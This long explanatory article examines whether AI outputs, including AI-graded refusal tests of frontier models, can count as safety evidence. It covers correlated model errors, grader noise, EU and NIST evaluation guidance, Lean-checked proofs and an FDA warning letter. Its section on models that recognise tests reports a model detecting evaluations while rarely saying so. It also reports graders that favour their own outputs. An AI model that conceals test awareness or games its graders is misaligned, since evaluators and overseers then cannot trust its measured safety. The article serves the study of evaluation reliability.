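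Kohli also calculates how many independent votes a panel of k models is worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For the nine models, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more similar models can never raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes. For exact reruns, φ = 1 and the formula gives one vote for any number of runs.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas the figure would have been 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people often disagree about these sentences, so some of the errors are debatable.

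*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

A test-taker couldn't have used that last figure, because nothing shows which model is right. An engineer reviewing the pump can often tell by reading the requirement that a model objects to. Running several models is therefore more useful for finding possible problems, all of which an engineer then checks, than for deciding by majority vote. If none of the models finds a problem, that result deserves much less weight than one would expect from the number of models.

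*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The manufacturer should measure this overlap using defects it has planted itself.

A human reviewer may add more than another model would. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, those three models are worth about 1.2 independent votes, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. This comparison supports giving the second review to an engineer who starts from the hazard of an overdose and works backwards, although forecasting is a different task from reviewing requirements.

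### Does deterministic output hide risk?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue against making deterministic output the default goal. A language model gives a range of possible answers with different probabilities, and a system that always returns one of them hides the rest. They report that some dangerous outputs appear only when a tester samples many times and varies the prompt, so a test with one deterministic answer per prompt makes a model look safer than it is. Models that seemed perfectly reliable with an instruction's standard wording also failed fairly often when the team reworded it.

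The medical study *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* counted 34 combinations of a patient case and a model that produced at least one dangerous answer. In 31 of them, the model gave a dangerous answer in some rounds but not in others. A tester who ran each combination once could easily have recorded many of them as safe.

But the argument conflates how many outputs to sample with whether anyone can obtain a particular output again. A deterministic server that gives each request its own seed, as SGLang can, allows many different outputs and makes each one repeatable. The pump's manufacturer could run the review with 200 seeds, see the spread of verdicts, and later reproduce run 143 exactly if that run had produced an objection. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repeatability is extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing and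 some scientific audits, but they object that determinism also makes an exploit reliably repeatable once found. That is a fair concern about a public chatbot, but an engineer investigating a bad review would want to reproduce the failure reliably.

Variation from a busy server cannot replace deliberate sampling, because at temperature zero it changes the output only when the most likely tokens are nearly tied. An AI reviewer could report no problems in every temperature-zero run on such a server and still object to requirement 212 in three out of ten sampled runs.

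A tool that always uses the same seed needs to be tested with different inputs rather than different seeds. Users never see its answers with other seeds, so those answers are weak evidence about the ones users do see. The manufacturer can vary the inputs by rewording requirements, changing their order and planting different defects. Each new input gives new information, even if the tool would always answer the old one identically.

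## AI-graded tests of frontier models

AI developers have the same problem with variable outputs when they test their own models. Before releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, a developer wants evidence that the model will refuse dangerous requests. There are usually too many answers for people to read, so a second model grades them. Variation in either model's outputs can then change the result.

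### How the test works

Suppose a developer has 1,000 dangerous requests, including one that asks how to switch off the dose limit on a hospital infusion pump. A program sends each request to the new model and saves the answer. It then gives an AI grader the request, the answer and a rubric that describes each possible grade. The grader returns a grade, and the program counts the unsafe answers. The model passes if their share is below a limit the developer set in advance.

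Some answers are hard to grade. For example, a model might decline to switch off a dose limit but mention which service menu controls it. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave graders three options: refuse, partial and comply. A tester then has to decide whether "partial" counts as safe.

The program that reads the grades can also make mistakes. Larsen's program used whichever of the three category words appeared first in the grader's reply, so it would have counted "The assistant does not refuse" as a refusal. Such replies were probably rare, because Larsen had told the graders to choose exactly one category.

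### The tested model and the grader

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 answers are unsafe. Grader A catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, so it flags about 26 answers (16 unsafe and 10 safe). Grader B also catches 80% but wrongly flags 3% of safe ones, so it flags about 45 of the same 1,000 answers (16 unsafe and 29 safe). The developer then repeats the test with new seeds, and this time 30 answers are unsafe.

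| | Grader A reports | Grader B reports |
|---|---|---|
| First set of answers, 2% unsafe | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| Second set of answers, 3% unsafe | 3.4% | 5.3% |

Each row shows one set of the tested model's answers, and each column shows one grader. If the limit were 3%, the new model would pass only with grader A and the first set of answers.

In general, if a share u of the answers is unsafe, and the grader misses a share m of those and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, the reported share is

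u(1 − m) + (1 − u)f

When unsafe answers are rare, the second term can easily be larger than the first. With grader B, nearly two-thirds of the flags in the first set are false alarms.

To measure the two sources separately, the developer has to keep the answers. Grading the same answers again shows how much the grader varies. New answers to the same requests vary because of both models, so the developer has to subtract the grader's share. If the model answers a request K times and the grader grades each answer J times, the variance of the average grade for that request is

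V_model / K + V_grader / (K × J)

Suppose V_model is 0.04 and V_grader is 0.01. Grading one answer ten times gives a variance of 0.041, while grading ten answers once each gives 0.005. Neither approach corrects a grader that is consistently too lenient.

### How refusals change with seed and temperature

Larsen measured both kinds of variation in four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku graded the answers. Depending on the model, answers to the same request received different grades for 18% to 28% of the requests. Even at temperature zero, grades differed for 5% to 12% of the requests.

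The models' consistency varied with the type of request. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers got the same grade. By this measure, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Larger models may behave differently.

To isolate the grader's effect, Larsen looked at requests for which a model produced identical text with all five seeds at temperature zero, so any change in grade must come from the grader. Claude, the grader, gave mixed grades on 1 of 643 such requests with Llama 3.1 8B, but on 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B. A developer that measures a grader's noise on an old model therefore can't assume that the figure holds for a new one.

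Switching graders had a larger effect. Larsen had a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, grade about 35,000 of the same answers, which came from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It graded 5.6% of them as "comply", while Claude graded 8.3% that way. The two graders agreed on 89% of the answers, but most of those were refusals. Of the answers that at least one grader marked "comply", both did for only 41%.

A lenient grader can also distort comparisons between models. Qwen refused about 2 percentage points more often than Llama when Claude graded the answers, but nearly 8 points more often with the Llama grader. A developer trying to show that a new model refuses more often than the old one could therefore report a small or a large improvement from the same answers, depending on the grader.

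*SORRY-Bench* (2024), an earlier test of refusals, found that neither random sampling nor switching to greedy decoding significantly changed the overall refusal results of the models it checked. This finding and the finding that individual results flip can both be true, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in an overall rate. The average may be good enough for ranking models, but a developer fixing specific failures needs the result for each request.

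Larsen recommends at least three answers per request, because the majority grade among three matched the majority among all 20 about 95% of the time. But a majority grade hides rare failures, and a model that refuses 19 times and complies once still gives a persistent user the dangerous answer. For half of the 454 request-model pairs with at least one "comply", Larsen estimated that getting one would take two tries or fewer. The developer should report how many requests produced at least one unsafe answer, along with the number of tries.

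### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, who can sign a voluntary code as a way of complying. The code's chapter on these duties, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers risks such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

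In a full risk assessment, signatories must ensure that their evaluations are internally valid (the results are accurate within the test), externally valid (the results are a good guide to behaviour outside it) and reproducible. Reproducibility means that the same data, code, techniques and conditions give consistent results, so that other researchers can check them. "Consistent" doesn't have to mean identical, so the requirement is closest to statistical agreement, although the definition sets no error rate.

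The Code gives examples of how a company may show reproducibility:

- Independent third parties reproduce the results, or peer reviewers approve them.
- The company securely gives the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, adequate amounts of the test data, code and documentation.
- The company uses public interfaces, standards and tools.

Only the first of these can involve repeating the test. Handing over the code makes a rerun possible but doesn't show what the rerun would find. The Code covers repetition more directly under internal validity, where its examples include rerunning evaluations many times under different conditions. They also include agreement between human graders, but nothing specific to AI graders.

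Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report that explains how it scored each relevant evaluation and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but too few to check whether the grader is accurate. If the grader is wrong about 2% of answers, five random samples will contain no mistake 90% of the time (0.98^5). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and anyone assessing an AI-graded test should do so.

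Signatories must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Regrading a test requires the model's actual answers, so a description cannot replace them.

### What NIST and the International Network recommend

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has produced two relevant documents. The first, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated tests of language models. NIST released an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

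*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes several of the draft's practices. The draft says evaluators should document the test settings, including the number of trials per question, and state the limits of their claims. They should also consider reporting results for individual questions as well as totals. The draft lists publishing transcripts as an emerging practice. It identifies two sources of random variation, the sampling of the model's answers and the choice of questions. A developer using an AI grader has to account for the grader as a third source.

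The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement rather than an option to weigh against cost. They tested 14 models and ran each task five times. They point out that two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. A developer can fix or block the tasks a model always fails, but can't do this if the model fails different tasks each time.

NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, covers the statistics of model evaluation. NIST's *New Report* explains that evaluators should decide whether their score measures benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions, and it has a wider margin of error because the test contains only some of them. A claim that a model refuses dangerous requests is usually about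 generalized accuracy, since real users won't repeat the developer's 1,000 requests word for word.

The document also shows how to split the variation in scores into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. In one comparison, models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. They were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but some table questions were much harder for them than others. More trials per question reduce the uncertainty from inconsistency, but only more questions reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

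The third document, *Best Practice*, was published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies in ten jurisdictions, including the US, the UK, the EU and Japan. It is the most specific of the three about AI graders. It recommends that evaluators keep two sets of full logs, one of the tested model doing the tasks and one of the grader judging its answers. Both the model and the grader need a run record with the usual details, such as the model version, provider, test code and all settings. Evaluators should also note the purpose of each run so that readers can tell a trial run from the final one, tune their prompts on different questions from those used for the final score, and report uncertainty and any signs that the model recognised the test.

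Evaluators should compare an AI grader's results with human judgements on a representative sample, but this isn't enough when failures are rare. A representative sample of 200 answers from the first test above would contain only about four unsafe ones, too few to estimate how many the grader misses. People should instead read every flagged answer to check whether it is unsafe, along with a random sample of the rest. The developer can also plant answers known to be unsafe and count how many the grader catches.

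The document covers tests of what models can do. It excludes refusal tests and tests of how models tend to behave, although its advice on logs and graders applies equally to them.

### How complete published results are

Most published results omit at least one basic detail of how the test was run. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,843 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They checked whether each result was reported with the temperature and output length limit and, for tests of agents, a few more details such as the test plan. At least one of these items was missing from 96.5% of results, and the test plan was missing from every agent result.

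Developers disclosed fewer of the basic settings behind their results than outsiders did. In 180 cases where both had reported a result for the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and developers supplied none.

The check covers only published information, so a developer may have a complete record in its own files. A missing temperature setting matters less for models that no longer let users change it. But the check doesn't require reporting the seed or hardware, so a result could pass and still be impossible to rerun.

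For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When different organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Some of those gaps may be ordinary sampling variation, which the threshold does not account for, but a reader can't tell without the evaluation settings.

### Graders that repeat the same mistake

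A score can be repeatable because the grader makes the same mistakes every time. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that models preferred their own output to better human work. A developer that uses one of its models to grade the next could get an inflated score on every run. Larsen's results don't show this bias. The Llama grader was more lenient than Claude towards both Qwen and Llama, but the difference was larger for Qwen (about 9 percentage points) than for Llama (about 4).

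Models can also be poor judges of difficult questions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. A model guessing at random would do that well about one time in 25. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November, two scored close to chance and one scored below it. Choosing between research proposals is much harder than recognising a refusal, so these results are weak evidence of how well models grade simple refusal tests. They are more relevant when a grader must judge whether an agent's long series of actions was an attempt to evade its instructions.

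Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes, and nine models in Kohli's study were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Fixed answer keys can also be wrong. The Princeton researchers found that grading errors in a customer-service test made agents look overconfident when they were right. After they removed the faulty tasks, almost every agent looked better at predicting its own success.

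### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises the test on every run, the score will be stable but still be weak evidence of how the model behaves with real users.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, similarly describes more signs that the model recognized tests than GPT-6 Astra had shown.

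A model can suspect a test without acting differently. But suppose a model gave no unsafe answers in the 96% of cases where it suspected a test, and gave unsafe answers in 5% of the others. The developer would measure an overall rate of 0.2% unsafe answers, however often they repeated the test. If real users' requests never made the model suspicious, 5% of its answers to them would be unsafe.

Reading the transcripts may not reveal that a model recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites the institute's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The International Network similarly warns that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

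A better check is for the developer to rewrite a request that looks like a test so that it resembles an ordinary user's message, then compare the rates of unsafe answers to the two versions. A large difference suggests that recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, although the rewriting may also have changed the request's difficulty. If there is no difference, the model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

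### Secret models and secret tests

Developers have good reasons to keep some tests secret. If the questions become public, they can end up in a later model's training data and raise its score without making it safer. Publishing the answers to questions about weapons could also do harm. The tested version may be unavailable too, either because it was an early snapshot or because the developer removed its safeguards to see what the model could do without them.

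| | The test is public | The test is secret |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can use the tested version | They can repeat the test and compare scores | They can write a similar test, but a different score may come from the different questions |
| Outsiders cannot use the tested version | They can examine the questions and rubric, and regrade any published answers | They can only read the developer's description |

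Regrading published answers checks the grader but not the tested model. It also doesn't show whether the developer published every answer. If the questions are secret, the developer can at least publish a hash of them before the test, so that an auditor who later sees them can confirm they haven't changed.

NIST has started to offer another arrangement, in which it tests models on data that developers haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme will begin with models that process images as well as text. The arrangement keeps the questions out of training data and takes the scoring away from the developer. Other outsiders still can't repeat the test, so they have to trust NIST instead of the company.

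An auditor with access to the model can do much more than one without it. The EU Code generally requires signatories to have independent evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. The company must give evaluators enough computing time for reruns and adequate access, which can include the model's internal numbers, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs without permission, which helps keep their questions secret.

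Government testers already get some access to model snapshots. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes methods that the AI Security Institute has applied to a pre-release snapshot. Outsiders can repeat that exact test only if the developer gives them the same snapshot.

For the test with 1,000 requests, an auditor could work through these steps:

1. Compare the full logs with the test plan, and account for every missing or repeated run.
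2. Have people read all 45 answers that grader B flagged in the first set, and a random sample of the 955 it passed, without seeing the grades.
3. Give the same answers to a grader from another company and examine the disagreements.
4. Ask the same snapshot a random selection of the requests again, several times each.
5. Add new requests that the developer has never seen, including some without any sign of a test.
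6. Check that the tested snapshot is the one the developer plans to release, or find out what changed.

The second step takes the most human time, and it can't rule out every miss. If people read 300 of the 955 passed answers and find nothing unsafe, the other 655 could still include several unsafe ones. If seven of the 955 were unsafe, a random sample of 300 would miss all seven about 7% of the time.

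An auditor can publish the number of answers checked, the grader's error rates, and the range of scores across reruns without revealing any test questions. Readers still have to trust the auditor, so the report should also state who chose the auditor, who paid for the audit, and what access the developer refused.

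## Deciding at sign-off

Whoever signs off a safety case has to decide whether each AI output in it may support a claim alone, may only support other evidence, or should not count. Five questions lead to that decision. The question about checking the output directly comes before those about records and reruns, because a successful check makes them unnecessary.

1. Is the output a finding or an all-clear? Many outputs are both, and the assessor should split them. A "pass" from an AI grader is an all-clear for one transcript.
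2. Can someone check the content without the model? An engineer can read a flagged requirement, and a program can check a mathematical proof. If the check succeeds, the assessor can stop here.
3. Is the run record complete? It has to establish what text the model received, what its instructions were, which version answered, and how many other runs there were. A missing seed matters less if the safety case relies on many runs with different seeds.
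4. Does a rerun match, or do repeated runs stay within the limit in the plan? An exact match confirms only that the record is accurate. An all-clear also needs a count of how many planted defects the reviewer misses.
5. How much may rest on the output? This depends on the earlier answers and on the harm that an error could do.

| What the assessor has | Decision on the AI output |
|---|---|
| A finding that a person has confirmed in the source text | Sole evidence that the problem exists |
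| A finding that nobody has checked | Not evidence yet; someone must check it before sign-off |
| An all-clear, and an independent check that covers the whole claim | Sole evidence, together with the check |
| An all-clear with no such check and an incomplete record | Not at all |
| An all-clear with a complete record, but the runs exceed the limit or an objection is still open | Not at all until someone resolves the disagreement |
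| An all-clear with a complete record and no open objection, but no measured miss rate | Supporting evidence |
| The same, with runs within the limit and a measured miss rate | Supporting evidence, or sole evidence if the claim can tolerate that miss rate |

Under the last row, an AI-generated output will rarely be acceptable as the only evidence where an error could kill someone. To show with 95% confidence that the reviewer misses fewer than 1% of defects, a manufacturer would have to plant 299 defects and the reviewer would have to find them all, by the formula for repeated runs. The planted defects would also have to be as hard to spot as real ones.

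The most common result for a well-documented all-clear will be "supporting evidence". Some assessors will find that unsatisfying, but *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) warns of both unwarranted rejection of language models in safety engineering and over-reliance on them. It classifies uses by the model's autonomy, the impact of its work and how observable the result is. The question about checking the content without the model is mostly about observability.

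### Asking for output that someone can check

A manufacturer can make more of an AI output checkable by deciding its format before the run. In *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*, Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built to compare two versions of a long specification. For every change it reports, the model must copy the exact words from both versions. Ordinary software then looks for contradictions. For example, if the model reports that a passage is new but the old version contains something very similar, the software raises a warning.

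The pump's manufacturer could require the model to give a verdict on each of the 400 requirements and quote from each one. A short program could then confirm that all 400 requirement numbers appear and that every quotation matches the archived file. This check would have exposed the run in which the model received only 38 requirements.

These checks are much better at catching false statements than omissions. In a public test on two versions of a car-industry process standard, the tool first had to find the sections of the old version that corresponded to each new section. Working section by section was far better than giving one model the whole task in one prompt, but the pooled answers of three models still included only 79% of the relevant sections. A filter based on shared vocabulary raised the share of correct suggestions to 87%, but a filter can't add sections that no model suggested.

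### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how far an independent check can go. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model, Claude, to prove the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

The release was a poor record of an AI run. Diario TI's *Un matemático de Anthropic y Claude prueban la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Alpöge had a readable draft of more than 250,000 pages but decided not to publish it, and that none of the outlet's sources specified which version of Claude he used. A requirements review with that gap in its record would fail. The gap doesn't matter for the proof, because nobody needs to repeat Claude's search to check the result.

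Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks each step against a few rules of logic, and the check doesn't depend on how anyone thought of the step. The proof runs to 17 million lines, far too many for a person to read, but checking them is routine for the kernel.

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone describes as verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* gives them with the answers for this proof:

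- Is the statement the right one? Alpöge used the definition of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. It fits on one line, and Alpöge did not write it.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file. A rebuild on an isolated machine at MIT matched byte for byte.
- Does the code prove exactly that statement? A separate tool compared the two and confirmed that it does.
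- Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean? Every checking program accepted it, and it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The last question matters because Lean's kernel has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), adds that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The communities also ran the checks on an inert copy so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

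Reproducibility still mattered here, but it applied to checking the proof. Anyone with the file and a large enough computer can rerun a checker, and one of the checkers took 28 minutes. Rerunning a checker takes fewer resources and is more convincing than rerunning the AI, since a second search by Claude might find a different proof or none.

### The statement has to match the real requirement

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at once. This is true of the proof's steps, but no proof checker can rule out that the formal statement means something other than the Riemann hypothesis, which would make the result worthless. That risk is very small here because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions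 in Lean* 16 months before the proof, and experts had reviewed the definition in Mathlib.

A pump manufacturer has no such library and would have to write its own formal statement. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) shows how that can go wrong. Suppose the formal specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. Similarly, the pump manufacturer might prove that no single dose exceeds the limit. The proof would be valid, but requirement 212 would still allow an unlimited series of doses.

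*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) gives the exact condition. Let R_I be the set of behaviours that the plain-language requirement accepts, and R_F the set that the formal specification accepts. The specification is sound if

R_F ⊆ R_I

which means that it accepts nothing the requirement would reject. It is complete if R_I ⊆ R_F, so that it accepts everything the requirement would. For safety, soundness matters more. A long series of permitted doses is in R_F but not in R_I, so the single-dose specification is unsound.

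The verifier cannot detect defects like this. Amster and colleagues used 182 pairs in which the formal specification did not match the requirement, and all of them passed verification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

Another model can help find such mismatches, but it also makes mistakes. When Amster and colleagues showed a model each Dafny specification with its requirement and asked whether the two matched, it rejected 20% of the correct specifications. It also missed a quarter of the mismatches created by altering the requirement. A model that has just read the requirement "sort a list" tends to interpret the specification as describing sorting. Their tool therefore has one model describe the specification in plain English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compare that description with the requirement. On Dafny, this caught 94.5% of the defects.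 Its advantage over a well-instructed single model shrank as the judging model got stronger, and almost disappeared with the strongest.

Engineers can use the method without a model. An engineer who has not seen the requirement writes down what the formal statement guarantees, and a clinician compares that with what the pump must do. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that only the user knows what the user meant, so a person has to make the final comparison. But *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of formal specifications in Lean, warns that people evaluating specifications directly can miss subtle bugs. The audit found some defects only when Claude tried to write proofs from the specifications.

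A certificate also covers only the formal proof, not any document that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0. Asked to write the argument in Lean, the model produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted it even though the written argument was wrong.

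Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A safety assessor should still take the warning seriously, because if a manufacturer files a formal proof with ten pages of AI-written explanation, the assessor will probably read the explanation, which nobody has checked.

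Most all-clears can't have a certificate. The pump reviewer's conclusion is about sentences in English, and whether a dose is an overdose depends on the drug, the patient and how nurses use the pump. A manufacturer can formalise the dose arithmetic, but usually not the claim that 400 requirements cover every way the pump could harm someone.

### What the NASA study found about supervision

Where there is no certificate, a person usually does the checking. Graydon and Lehman found no demonstration that language models work for safety arguments, and they explain why the existing tests provide so little evidence about supervision. Eight of the works they surveyed had tested how well language models worked for this purpose, in three ways.

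In some tests, models answered questions about safety-case notation. The answers are in online manuals, so a good score doesn't show that a model can build an argument. Other tests checked whether a model could reproduce something people had written. In one, a model looked for objections to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and fully matched more than half of the known objections. But the examples in these tests came from papers older than the models' training data, so a model might have remembered them, and they were much smaller than a real safety case. The remaining tests compared models or prompts with one another, which can show which is best but not whether it is good enough.

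Graydon and Lehman object that these tests measure only the model, while safety depends on the whole process, including the people who supervise it. They list 14 open questions, such as whether engineers will still notice evidence against a claim and look for more evidence when they need it. They worry that automation makes the necessary thinking harder and more tempting to skip. They also want a fair comparison, because if a model is useful for having learned common objections to safety arguments, a manufacturer could give its engineers a checklist of those objections instead.

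A repeat with current models would surely give better scores, but it would not answer the questions about supervision unless it also measured the engineers.

### How often reviewers catch errors

Studies of how well engineers check AI-written safety work are still hard to find, though some exist for doctors. *For the record*, a review of tools that turn speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a large improvement, but few safety engineers would accept the remaining rate. The paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to notice what is missing.

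In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians worked from 50 notes drafted by a language model. An audit of the drafts found one invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. The audit also found six omissions. When the physicians wrote the same notes by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time, so those items were probably not very important. One invented item is not enough to estimate how often reviewers catch such errors, but it is a reason to care about who does the review.

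AI reviewers are easier to test in large numbers. In the experiment reported in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers checked AI-written drafts, some of which contained one wrong figure, and could look up a limited number of figures in the sources. The results, from 25 faulty drafts for each limit, were:

| Source lookups allowed | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
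| 9 | 100% |

Reading a draft without opening a source caught no errors, because a plausible wrong figure looks like a correct one. People might do better or worse, but they face the same difficulty. An engineer who reads an AI reviewer's report without reading the requirements is unlikely to notice what the report left out.

The experiment also gives a way to decide when a full check is worth the time. Each lookup took 3 minutes, so nine took 27 minutes, while an error that escaped took up 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking everything therefore saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. For the pump, suppose a full reading of the requirements takes 40 hours and a recall takes 40,000 hours of work. The reading then saves time on average if the chance of a defect is above 0.1%, even without counting the harm to patients.

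Even good reviewers miss omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the combined output may have been tiring to read. Subtle errors are also harder to catch. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three of the stronger systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest planted errors, while two open-weight models built for reviewing papers caught fewer than 3% of errors of any kind.

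A model can also miss a defect because the text doesn't state the rule that the code breaks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes AI reviews of short programs that broke a convention of their field. One program called for aircraft maintenance only when both the flying hours and the number of flights had passed their thresholds, although either should have been enough. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much the code revealed. The experiment used only five programs, but it is a good reason not to accept a second model as the independent check when both models lack the same rule.

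The missing minimum wait in requirement 212 is also an omission. The best protection is a list, written before anyone sees the AI output, of what each requirement of that type must contain. For drug delivery requirements, the list might include a maximum dose, a maximum rate, a minimum wait and a limit on the hourly total. An engineer who fills in the list for requirement 212 will have to leave the minimum wait box empty, and an empty box is much easier to notice than a missing phrase. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports that models were more likely to leave gaps or make unsupported statements when a task combined information from several documents, which suggests spending extra time on the outputs of such tasks.

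### The Purolea warning letter

A real case of missing review occurred at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The FDA inspected the company in October 2025 and sent it a warning letter on 2 April 2026. *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* describes the letter as the agency's first relating to AI.

According to the FDA's letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company used AI agents to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how to make each product. The FDA cited the company for not reviewing these documents to make sure they were accurate and met the manufacturing rules.

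The inspectors also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, the work of showing that a manufacturing process reliably gives a product of the right quality. The company replied that it hadn't known of the legal requirement because the AI agent "never told you it was required", in the FDA's words. A person who checked the agents' documents line by line might have found every line correct and still not noticed that validation was missing, so the reviewer needed to know the rules independently of the agent.

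Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, the FDA requires an authorised person in the company's quality unit, which approves products and procedures, to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the action does not mean the agency is against AI.

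The failure at Purolea was in review, not reproducibility. The FDA did not object that the agents might give different answers on another day, or ask for prompts, seeds or reruns. The violation would have been the same if the agents had produced identical documents every time. The company would have avoided this violation if a qualified person had corrected and approved one set of documents, even if the agents produced a different set on every run.

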